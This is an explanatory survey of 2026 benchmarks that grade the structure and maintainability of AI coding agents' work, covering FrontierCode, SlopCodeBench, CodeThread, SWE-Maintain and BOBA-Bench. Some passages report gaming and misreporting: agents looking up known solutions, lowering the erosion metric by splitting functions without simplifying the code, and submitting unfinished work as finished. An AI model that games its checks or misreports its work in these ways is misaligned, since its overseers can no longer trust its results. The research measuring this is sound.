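Because each set contains the smaller ones, subtraction gives a score for each third of the benchmark. On the hardest 100 tasks, Opus 4.8 earned 100 × 34.3 = 3,430 points, of which 50 × 13.4 = 670 came from the hardest 50. It therefore averaged (3,430 − 670) ÷ 50, or about 55%, on the middle 50 tasks and, by the same calculation, about 87% on the easiest 50. These figures are approximate because the effort setting that scored best may differ from set to set.

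The Context cites the 13.4% as evidence that leading models are still weak at writing mergeable code for demanding projects. That figure covers only the hardest third of the tasks, which Cognition selected for difficulty. Opus 4.8 already scored close to the maximum on the easiest third, which came from the same group of maintainers.

One day after the launch, Scott Wu of Cognition announced in *A new top scorer just one day after our benchmark released!* that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 29.3% on the hardest 50 tasks, more than twice Opus 4.8's score.

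By September, Cognition was using version 1.1. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version allows legitimate internet use but gives zero to any attempt caught looking up a source that contains the solution. It reports results for the hardest 100 tasks and for all 150. Cognition used the benchmark to promote its own model, SWE-2. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on the hardest 100 tasks, at a much lower cost than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 50.9%.

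A difference of 0.9 points means little on 100 tasks. When scores average about 50%, the choice of tasks alone can give a standard error of up to five points. Comparing two models on the same tasks reduces this uncertainty, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. The reduction is probably still too small to rank models less than a point apart. Users of the forum Hacker News objected to the lack of error bars. They also asked whether reporting only the best effort setting inflates the results, since the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high.

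The score also depends on the agent, the software that runs the model. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among the agents that Cognition used. According to The Context, a Cognition team member acknowledged that some models do better with another developer's agent than with their own developer's.

The September results are mixed on whether quality lags behind behaviour. SWE-2 came from further training of Kimi K3, and it scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode and 4.5 points higher on a newer version of DeepSWE, which tests only behaviour, so this comparison shows no sign of a lag. Comparing SWE-2 with its predecessor, SWE-1.7, does suggest one. SWE-1.7 had scored 42.0% on FrontierCode and 37.7% on DeepSWE, and SWE-2 gained only 8 points on FrontierCode but 35 on DeepSWE. However, this comparison is less close because the two models were built on different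 base models. The FrontierCode score is also a poor measure of quality alone, because a model can get zero for wrong behaviour, untidy scope or poor style.

### Version 2.0: harder tasks and stricter blockers

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0*, published on 27 October 2026, introduced a new set of tasks, including security repairs and performance improvements, from 55% more projects. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria.

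| Model | Version 1.1, hardest 100 tasks | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

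Every score fell because the benchmark became harder. Adding blockers can by itself lower scores substantially. If a model has a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of clearing all of them when there are 10 and a 49% chance when there are 14.

Several comparisons between versions are therefore misleading. The best score was 13.4% at the launch in June and 45.5% in October, but the first figure comes from the 50 hardest tasks of version 1.0 and the second from a different set. Opus 4.8's 34.3% and Opus 5.5's 54.6% both come from sets of 100 hard tasks, but the second was scored under version 1.1, which had new rules on internet use. The 20-point difference is therefore only a rough guide to progress. The safest comparisons are between models tested on the same version and the same set, such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June or the eight models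 within either column above. The results don't cover models released after 27 October.

Cognition has a conflict of interest because it grades its competitors, but the table gives some evidence that it did not design the test to favour its own model. That model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth. Cognition also does not seem to have trained SWE-2 narrowly for version 1.1. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and by 6.2 on the new one, so the benefit of Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks.

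A score of 45.5% is still hard to interpret without knowing how people would do. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, compared with 60% in version 1.0. Cognition says that its audits often found subtle unhandled cases in the merged code, and that in one project an agent found a security vulnerability. Some merged changes would therefore probably fail the rubric. METR could correct for strict reviewers because it had also shown them human-written changes. Making the same correction for FrontierCode would require grading ordinary human pull requests with its rubrics.

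### Thoroughness: requirements that the agent has to infer

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. Thoroughness criteria check for correct behaviour that the task description doesn't mention but that an agent could infer from the description and the existing code. They catch solutions that do what the description literally asks but leave a serious fault in place or add a new one.

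Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions specify which features to leave out, how to treat values that Python considers equal, and a minimum speedup of 5,000 times. The problem is hard, but the agent has to infer little about what the customer wants.

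In one of Cognition's examples of thoroughness, the description reports a bug in one part of the code, and a thorough agent also fixes the same bug in a closely related part. If the library in the `parse_duration` example had a second function, `parse_interval`, with a copy of the faulty loop, an agent that repaired only the first would pass a test of the reported case but fail a thoroughness criterion. Trae made a similar mistake in the django-11276 task, where it updated `escape()` but not `urlize()`. A search of the code for the old encoding could have led it to `urlize()`, so the issue didn't need to mention that function.

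Thoroughness criteria come close to a fault that OpenAI found in older benchmarks, tests that check behaviour missing from the description. The difference is whether a careful engineer could have discovered the requirement. Such an engineer could find a second copy of the same bug. But nothing in the sympy-18199 issue, which is about a missing zero, suggests that the function should also start to accept numbers that aren't prime. django-10973 is a harder case, because a careful engineer might convert the database password to text as a precaution or might reasonably assume it is always text.

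The maintainer who writes the rubric decides where to draw this line, and someone who knows a project well may think a requirement is obvious when a newcomer would miss it. Having researchers solve some of the tasks is a sensible safeguard because it shows what an outsider can work out from the same information. A new contributor who was unsure about the password could ask the maintainer, but a FrontierCode agent has to decide alone.

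## Needle in the Repo and SlopCodeBench: measuring the structure of code

Writing a FrontierCode rubric takes more than 40 hours, and the rubric works for only one task. Grading design would take much less work if a program could measure the code itself. Programmers have used such static measures since the 1970s. Two benchmarks from March 2026 grade structure automatically. Needle in the Repo checks each change against a design rule chosen for that task, while SlopCodeBench applies the same formulas to every program.

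### What static measures count

*Cyclomatic complexity* is the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, start at 1 and add 1 for each point where the code can go two ways, such as an `if` or a loop. Here is a simplified `parse_duration`:

```python
def parse_duration(text):
    if text == "":
        raise ValueError("empty duration")
    total = 0
    for part in text.split():
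        number, unit = int(part[:-1]), part[-1]
        if unit == "h":
            total += number * 3600
        elif unit == "m":
            total += number * 60
        else:
            raise ValueError("unknown unit")
    return total
```

The code branches at four points: the two `if` lines, the `elif` and the `for` loop. Its cyclomatic complexity is one more than that, or 5. The `else` adds nothing because it is where the code goes when neither condition holds.

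*Cognitive complexity* is meant to measure how hard code is to follow, so nesting adds extra points. The first `if` and the loop add 1 each, the `if` inside the loop adds 2, and the `elif` and `else` add 1 each, for a total of 6. *Duplication* is the share of lines that repeat other lines, exactly or with small changes. Copies are risky because someone who fixes a bug in one may miss the other.

These scores can fall whether or not the code becomes easier to extend. Suppose an engineer puts the numbers 3,600 and 60 in a table and replaces the three branches with a single lookup. The cyclomatic complexity falls from 5 to 3, and supporting days now takes only one new table entry. If the engineer instead moves the three branches unchanged into a second function, each function scores 3. The highest score also falls from 5 to 3, but the program still has the same four decision points, and supporting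 days still takes a new branch.

### Needle in the Repo: one design rule per task

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ projects, each designed to test one aspect of maintainability, such as reusing existing code, keeping modules independent or separating calculations from logging. The agent gets the project and an ordinary request that doesn't mention the required design. Hidden functional tests then check the program's behaviour, and a short program written for that task, called a structural probe, checks the source code for that design. A solution must pass both. Ten of the tasks involve a single change, and the other 11 involve a series of requests, with each change building on the code from the one before.

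One series concerns a function, `add`, that adds two numbers. The agent must make it work first for whole numbers (`int`), then for two kinds of decimal number (`float` and `double`), and finally for very large whole numbers (`long long`). Of the 23 model configurations that Zhu and colleagues tested, 17 wrote a separate function for each type:

```cpp
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
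// ...and the same again for float and long long
```

C++ also allows a template, a single definition that the compiler adapts to any type:

```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

Both versions give the right answers. The probe checks for a generic definition and allows at most one function for a specific type, so it rejects the first version. Zhu and colleagues reason that each new type would need another copy of the function. General complexity measures would miss this difference, because every function in both versions has a cyclomatic complexity of 1.

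Whether the template is better depends on what the project needs next. If the next request is for another type, the template already handles it. If the request is to make whole-number addition report results too large to store, without changing decimal addition, the separate functions are easier to change. After three requests for new types, a fourth is a reasonable guess, but the probe's result still depends on that prediction. Functions this short are also easy to rewrite if the prediction is wrong.

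Running the 23 configurations on the 21 tasks gave 483 outcomes. In 175 of them (36.2%) the solution passed both checks, and in 64 (13.3%) it passed the functional tests but had the wrong structure. By these counts, 27% of the solutions accepted by a grader that ran only functional tests would have had the wrong structure. However, the paper's counts are inconsistent. One of its tables lists only 32 solutions that passed the functional tests but had the wrong structure, including 13 for `add`, which would lower the share to 15%.

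Configurations passed 53.5% of the single-change tasks but only 20.6% of the series. They did worst at keeping modules independent, with two successes in 46 attempts. On five tasks, every configuration failed.

Models generally did better when they ran as agents that could look through the project's files. The 11 agent configurations passed 45.0% of the tasks on average, compared with 28.2% for the 12 that called a model directly. The two groups didn't contain the same models, but eight of the nine model families tested both ways did better as agents. Zhu and colleagues caution that the setups differed in several respects, and they ran each configuration only once per task. The agents could not run commands, so they may do better in ordinary use.

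### When a structural probe is wrong

A probe has to detect a design from its traces in the code. In one task, the agent has to let users type a filter such as `status=open, priority=3`, and it should reuse the project's existing code for validating filters. The probe searches for signs of duplicate validation, including `std::stoi`, a C++ function that turns text into a number. An agent could pass the `std::stoi` check while duplicating the validation with a different conversion function, or fail it by using `std::stoi` for something harmless.

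Like hidden tests, probes can be too narrow. One sorting task requires a new, smaller interface to some data, and the probe checks for names such as `SortView`. Zhu and colleagues argue that this check reflects the project's existing pattern, not a naming preference. But a suitable interface with an unexpected name could still fail, much as a correct pylint fix could fail because it lacks a function called `get_annotation`.

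During development, the researchers tried each probe on good solutions, tempting shortcuts and near misses, and revised it until it reliably separated the good solutions from the others. They did not measure how often the finished probes misjudged agents' solutions. Running a probe takes almost no resources, but an expert has to design each one together with its project, which limits how many tasks this method can supply.

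### SlopCodeBench: agents live with their own code

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) avoid writing a design rule for every task. Their benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps, for a total of 196 steps. The agent starts with an empty folder and writes a program for the first step. At each later step it gets new requirements and its own earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. The requirements describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work from it in later steps.

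One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, at first only in Python. Later steps add JavaScript and C++, then searches based on the code's structure, then automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. An agent that writes Python's rules directly into the search function, instead of keeping each language's rules separate, will have to rewrite much of it.

Hidden tests check the behaviour, and two formulas measure the code. The first, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

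mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and three functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72, and the small ones have 4 × √16 = 16 each, or 48 together. Erosion is 72 ÷ 120, or 0.60.

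The second formula measures verbosity:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both ÷ all lines

To find wasteful lines, Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 pattern-matching rules. The benchmark's web page, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, gives examples from a longer list, such as writing code to find the smaller of two values when Python has a built-in `min()`. If a 100-line program has 20 wasteful lines and 15 duplicated ones, and five lines are both, its verbosity is 0.30.

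### How the code changed from step to step

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps. The tests for each step include all the earlier ones. Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7.

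Claude Opus 4.7's solution to one eight-step problem shows how this happens. Its `main()` function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the last step it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had dropped the library and written two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, without moving the shared logic into a helper.

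Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, taking up to 30 versions from each project's history:

| | Agents' programs | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Agent and human code differ greatly in their average levels, but their rates of growth are hard to compare. Each step adds substantial features to an agent's program, while two sampled versions of a human program may differ by one small fix or by years of work.

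The scores of human projects also raise doubts about what the measures mean. Erosion averages 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks on GitHub) and 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100. Popular projects may face harder problems, but their erosion scores don't show them to be better built. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This repeats a lot of code but lets a developer change one model without touching the others.

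### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried adding quality instructions to the prompt. In the "anti-slop" version, they told agents to avoid huge functions, heavy nesting, long chains of `if` and `else`, and needless checks.

| Model | Erosion, basic prompt | Erosion, anti-slop | Steps fully correct, basic prompt | Steps fully correct, anti-slop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 11.2% | 11.2% |
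| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

A short list of instructions brought two models below the human average of 0.34. Much of the gap therefore reflects how agents write by default rather than the best they can do. But the instructions nearly describe what the formula measures, which makes a lower score less impressive. The code started out better but generally still got worse from step to step. GPT 5.4 was the only model whose code improved between the first and last steps.

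The effect on correctness is uncertain. GPT 5.5's drop looks serious, but these percentages can change a lot by chance because one early mistake can make every later step fail. Another prompt, which told agents to plan before coding, also reduced erosion, but by less. The two prompts raised costs by about 12% on average.

Vague requests to improve code may do little. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examined repeated requests for agents to refactor, which means to reorganise code without changing its behaviour. Only 7.2% to 20.6% of the resulting changes were recognised refactoring operations, such as moving code or extracting a function. Most were ordinary edits, and agents sometimes undid and redid their own work.

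### Newer models

Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark, has since published results for newer models. "Core tests" check behaviour that the requirements state or show directly.

| Model and reasoning effort | Steps fully correct | Steps passing core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 66.3% | 0.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 69.4% | 0.56 |
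| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 74.0% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 71.9% | 0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 72.5% | 0.47 |

Erosion and the share of fully correct steps have both hardly improved since GPT 5.5, so these results don't show structure falling behind correctness. More reasoning effort reduced erosion, but for Opus 5.5 it also raised the cost of each step from $0.99 to $4.17 without making more steps correct. Verbosity fell to 0.16 for GPT-6 Astra at extra-high effort, but that figure is hard to trust because the same leaderboard lists 0.83 for wasteful lines alone, which should never exceed total verbosity.

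A smaller run by the company HumanLayer, on six of the problems, gave higher scores. Fable and Sol each got 10 of 30 steps fully correct, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Still Thinks Long-Running Coding Agents Stink*, but every model still accumulated defects as the problems went on. HumanLayer sells tools for supervising agents, and its founder acknowledges that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

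### Lowering a metric without improving the code

The erosion formula has the weakness that the `parse_duration` example showed. In the program with an erosion of 0.60, the large function makes 11 decisions. If an agent splits it into two functions with six and five decisions, their complexities are 7 and 6. No function now has a complexity above 10, so erosion falls to zero, even if the split makes the code harder to follow. Splitting a long function is often good practice, but the formula scores a sensible split the same as an arbitrary one.

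*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) tested giving agents complexity scores as they work. Erosion fell, but the study confirms that splitting functions can lower it without simplifying the decisions. For Claude Haiku on SlopCodeBench, reminders without the scores reduced erosion by 0.383, and adding the scores reduced it by only another 0.045. The study also hid several measures from the agents, including verbosity, and most of these improved too, so the agents were probably not just gaming the formula. But they weren't being trained on the formula, so the result may not hold under training.

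Improving one measure can also make another worse. When the agents instead received feedback on how much of their code the tests covered, erosion rose by an average of 0.057 across three models.

Feedback from a metric can still prompt useful work. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026) compared agents refactoring code with and without a tool that scores code health. Without the tool, an agent typically made a single edit, often mostly renaming. With it, one agent split a large function into several helpers, then split the code further because the tool still reported a problem. This is a bigger structural change than renaming, but we can't tell from the higher score whether the last split helped readers.

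General formulas also miss design choices that a probe can check. Dobler (2026) reports in *KI-Agenten schreiben vorhandene Bibliotheksfunktionen neu* that agents rebuilt existing library functions in 73% to 100% of solutions in recent benchmarks. A tidy copy of a library function can have low erosion and verbosity, but the team now has to maintain it. A probe could check for a call to the library, but only if someone had thought of that rule in advance.

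Orlanski and colleagues found little evidence in their data that low erosion makes later work easier, which would be the best reason to reward it. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests it passed at the next step (−0.02) and a weak one with the next step's cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted both better (−0.21 and 0.50).

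## CodeThread and SWE-Maintain: judging code by the next change

A more direct way to test whether code is easy to change is to have someone change it. If agents' code carries technical debt, whoever works on it next should fail more often or need more time. Two experiments from 2026, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, give an agent the same follow-up task twice, once on human-written code and once on agent-written code.

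Without both runs, it is hard to say why a later task failed. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had agents carry projects through 5 to 15 large steps, always building on their own code. The agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step, but only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Leftover faults could explain this gap, but so could some projects being difficult at every step. Zeng and colleagues can't separate the two causes because they did not run each step from correct code as well. The same doubt applies to *ChainSWE* (2026), in which agents fix a series of bugs in one project and their success rate drops by up to 70% for the last bugs in the series.

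### CodeThread: one issue, two versions of the code

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) use a method called CodeThread to turn an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. They take the project as it was before the fix and delete the bodies of the functions involved, keeping their names and parameters. A language model describes what is missing, and an agent writes the functions again. The new code must pass the pass-to-pass tests, which check that the old behaviour is back. It must also fail the fail-to-pass tests, because otherwise the agent has already fixed the issue.

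An agent then attempts the original issue twice, once starting from the human code and once from the agent-written replacement. The benchmark's hidden tests grade both attempts. For `parse_duration`, one agent would rewrite the whole function so that "90m" still gives 5,400. Separate runs would then have to make "1h 30m" work, one starting from the human version and one from the rewrite.

Patel and colleagues drew 1,377 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and FeatBench, a set of feature requests. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, running each model once for each combination of task and starting point. To compare the models fairly, they used only the tasks on which all four had produced a valid first step.

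Success was lower on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, higher in three and unchanged in one. The largest fall was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The largest rise was 6.2 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on FeatBench. FeatBench had only 16 tasks left, so that rise is a difference of one task, and GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points there is a difference of two.

| Type of later task | Tasks | Average change on agent code, in points | Range across the four models |
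|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 210 | −4.05 | −7.6 to +0.5 |
| New feature | 104 | −6.25 | −15.4 to −2.9 |
| Refactoring | 70 | −8.21 | −15.7 to +2.9 |
| Feature and refactoring | 22 | −6.82 | −18.2 to 0 |

The average fall, weighted by the number of tasks, is about 5.5 points. Refactoring had the largest fall, which makes sense if agents' code is harder to reorganise, but GPT-5 was slightly better at refactoring agent code than human code.

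Familiarity could account for part of the fall. Models scored lower on the disguised projects in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, and a function that an agent has rewritten is partly disguised too.

### What went wrong on agent code

To look for causes, Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which an agent solved the later task from one starting point but not the other. The agent succeeded only on the human code in 64.7% of these cases and only on the agent code in the other 35.3%. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since an agent can get different results from two identical starts.

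They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each property of a case changes the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human code. An odds ratio of 1 means the property makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means each one-unit increase in the property doubles the odds.

| Property | Odds ratio | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cyclomatic complexity in the agent's first step | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
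| Extra cognitive complexity in the agent's first step | 1.00 | 0.67 to 1.48 |
| Extra lines in the agent's first step | 0.92 | 0.53 to 1.61 |
| First step changed how the code checks inputs or handles errors | 1.83 | 1.15 to 2.92 |
| Extra lines in the later change when built on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02 to 3.46 |
| Other models usually solve the later task | 1.42 | 1.12 to 1.78 |

Changes to input checks and error handling were more predictive than the usual static measures of the inherited code, which predicted almost nothing. In one TypeScript project, the agent's version added a `disabled` property to an option, and clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. The first step's tests missed this. The agent on the later task kept the property and also added it to a new option, and all nine of that task's tests failed.

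All the properties together improved the regression's predictions only modestly, and most failures remain unexplained. A model judge examined 262 failures in which the agent's first step had differed from the human code in more than style, and traced only 54 (20.6%) to that difference. The labels for input checks and error handling also came from a model judge. A person who reviewed 50 of these labels agreed with 48, but only after seeing the judge's answer and reasoning.

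Some of the changed behaviour may have come from the instructions. Patel and colleagues print a sample description for a function in the astronomy library astropy. It includes an instruction to raise an error when two inputs have incompatible dimensions, but its step-by-step account of the function includes no such check. An agent that followed the instruction could have added an input check that the human code never had.

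CodeThread's check on the first step also depends on how many pass-to-pass tests a task has. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that only 49.1% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks have any, compared with 97.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For the other public SWE-bench Pro tasks, requiring the agent's code to pass these tests would not catch any faults. The average fall was 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 3.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Undetected faults in the first step could explain the larger fall on SWE-bench Pro, although its tasks are also larger.

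### SWE-Maintain: failed work stays in the project

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) don't require the agent's earlier work to be correct. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 episodes from 50 Python projects. Each consists of three real changes from a project's history, in their original order. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines outside the tests.

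The agent attempts the second task from two starting points: the developers' code after the first change and its own. It does the same for the third task, when its own version contains two earlier changes. If the agent got an earlier task wrong, the mistake stays in the code and nobody tells the agent about it. Each task begins in a new session, so the agent's only record of its earlier work is the code.

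Pan and colleagues first replayed the developers' changes and confirmed that they passed the tests of every earlier task, excluding tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails on the agent's version, the cause must be something the agent did or failed to do. They ran five agent systems with two models each, which gave 1,996 comparisons.

| State of the agent's own code before the later task | Comparisons | Change in success on the new task, in points | New task solved and all earlier tests pass: developers' code | The same: agent's code |
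|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | −5.6 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. When an agent succeeded from both starting points, it used about the same number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), which suggests that its own code wasn't slower to work with.

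The agents' code failed earlier tests in 68% of the comparisons. Much of this is ordinary failure, not technical debt in the usual sense. By the paper's figures, agents failed the first task in about 57% of the runs where they went on to build on their own code. That work would have failed the hidden tests as soon as the agent submitted it, so a project that ran those tests would not have merged it.

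Some of the failures may also be unfair, because correct code can fail a test that assumes a different interface, as in the pylint task. In 26% of the failures, a name the test used was missing or a function took different parameters. But unfair tests can't explain the whole loss. When the inherited code ran and only gave wrong results, agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks than when they started from the developers' code.

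One reason is that agents reuse their own mistakes. In the project python_unidiff, which reads lists of code changes, an agent wrote a function that split its input into lines and lost the line endings. The next task was to accept text in a second place. The agent followed the developers' correct method when it started from their code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

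The disadvantage nearly vanished when the inherited code passed every earlier test. Pan and colleagues also removed the few tasks that earlier work had already solved or that they could not check. On the remaining 619, agents solved the new task and kept all earlier tests passing 2.7 points more often when they started from their own code, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 points less often to 6.1 points more often. Counting only the new task, they succeeded 1.1 points less often, and a loss of 3.8 points is still plausible. Changes of 17 lines also leave little room for a bad design.

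### A small fix that failed two tasks later

The project parse_crontab, which reads schedules for recurring jobs, is an example of trouble in code that had passed its tests. The first task was to make it work in Python 3, which replaced an older counting function, `xrange`, with one called `range`. The developer made the old name work throughout the file:

```python
if sys.version_info >= (3, 0):
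    xrange = range
```

The agent changed `xrange` to `range` only in the function that the task used. Both versions passed the tests of this task and the next. Later code from the project then used `xrange` elsewhere. When the agent had to make the program accept "-sun" at the end of a weekday range, 8 of the 10 tests failed because `xrange` didn't exist in its version.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent had fixed the symptoms without meeting the wider requirement. The criticism is reasonable, but the comparison also favours the developer. The people who wrote the later code could use `xrange` because they had already made it work. If the project had adopted the agent's version, anyone who wrote `xrange` would have seen the error when running the code in Python 3 and could have used `range` instead. Replaying a project's real history favours designs that fit what its developers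 did next, but other good designs might have led them to write different code.

### Regressions over longer histories

Three changes are a short test of maintenance. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks, which cover an average of 233 days and 71 commits each in a real project's history. An "architect" agent reads the tests the code doesn't yet pass and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them, and the two repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

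Most of the 20 models avoided regressions in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so in more than half. Chen and colleagues barred the programmer agent from running tests, so agents in ordinary use may cause fewer regressions. They also didn't compare agents' code with developers' code, so their results don't show whether agent-written code makes regressions more likely. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company on the benchmark's main measure, which tracks how many tests pass from round to round.

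Cuadron and Gupta's BOBA-Bench combines long histories with a comparison of starting points and uses models from as late as September 2026. It has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects. Ten models working alone ended with code that passed all the tests in 51% of attempts. Depending on the model, work on a request broke a previously passing test in 23% to 43% of attempts, and agents later repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed.

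Cuadron and Gupta had agents retry each request until their code passed, then gave them the next request on both that code and the developers' code. The 11 models ranged from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better on agent code than on the developers' code, with an average loss of about one point. The loss was statistically clear for three models. If poor structure builds up, the loss should grow as agents add more code, but for the five models tested first, the difference after 14 requests was still between −3.3 and +2.8 points.

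Undetected mistakes did much more damage. A request that followed an undetected mistake failed 9 to 19 points more often than the same request on the developers' code. When an agent learned that a check had failed and repaired the fault, the next request succeeded about as often as on code that was correct from the start. This is good evidence that the mistake itself causes the later failures, because the repair changes little else about the code.

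The comparison leaves out many difficult projects because agents never produced fully verified code for 40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model. Most of the projects are also small, with a median of 424 lines when the first chain begins, so even a badly organised one is easy to read in full.

On this benchmark, models have quickly become better at preserving earlier behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, caused a regression in 42.4% of its attempts, compared with 22.9% for Opus 5.5, released in September. The disadvantage of building on a model's own verified code also shrank, from 3.3 points to 0.6. The share of individual requests completed rose from 66.2% to 84.0%, so these results show no sign of maintenance falling behind.

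### Broken behaviour or poor structure?

Patel and colleagues conclude that agent code is less maintainable than human code, while Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of failing tests. Their evidence is more similar than their conclusions suggest. The clearest cause that CodeThread found in the code itself was changed error handling, which is also a change in behaviour. CodeThread's tests missed this change, whereas SWE-Maintain counted failures that its tests caught.

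Neither experiment found that conventional measures of code structure predict later problems. Pan and colleagues examined six properties of the agents' changes, including their size, their complexity and how many other parts of the program they affected, and none was clearly linked to failure on the next task. Chen and colleagues found that all 20 models' code scored worse than the developers' on the maintainability index, a formula based partly on cyclomatic complexity, but their comparison doesn't show that a worse score causes later failures.

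If most of the debt is broken behaviour, automated graders can detect much of it by rerunning the tests from every earlier task after each change, as many projects already do. Untested behaviour needs new tests. When an agent rewrites an existing function, as in CodeThread, graders can get the expected outputs and errors from the old version, as ProgramBench does from the original programs.

Having another model read the code is a poor substitute. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to accept or reject finished work and let them run their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5, the best at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, accepted 77.0% of the wrong solutions and rejected 7.8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter but no better at telling them apart, accepting 40.4% of the wrong solutions and rejecting 58.4% of the correct ones.

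Accumulated tests can't catch a choice like the one in parse_crontab, where both versions passed until new code arrived. A grader could try a later change, but one attempt is weak evidence of how easy the code is to work with. Suppose an agent succeeds at the later task about half the time, and a poor design lowers that by 5.5 percentage points, the average fall in CodeThread. The grader would need roughly 660 attempts on each version for the difference to reach two standard errors. At CodeThread's spending limit of $3 an attempt, that could cost nearly $2,000 for each version. A choice that breaks the later task almost every time would show up after a few attempts, but only if the grader picked a task that depends on it. A benchmark can take that task from the project's history, but for new software somebody has to guess the next request.

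The evidence so far suggests that broken behaviour is a larger problem than poor structure for agents that build on agent-written code. In BOBA-Bench, an undetected mistake in that code lowered scores by 9 to 19 points, while verified agent code lowered them by about one. Poor structure could still do more harm when agents make larger changes to bigger projects.

### When the next developer is a person

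In SWE-Maintain and BOBA-Bench, agents continue their own work. *SWE-Residual* (2026) instead provides 198 cases in which one agent takes over a task that another agent wrongly submitted as finished, each paired with a fresh start on the same task. In all three, though, the next developer is an agent. An agent can read a long, repetitive file in seconds, while a person may lose track of it, so code that is fine for the next agent could still be hard for a human team to work with. Patel and colleagues considered having people do the later tasks, but they would have needed to recruit too many developers.

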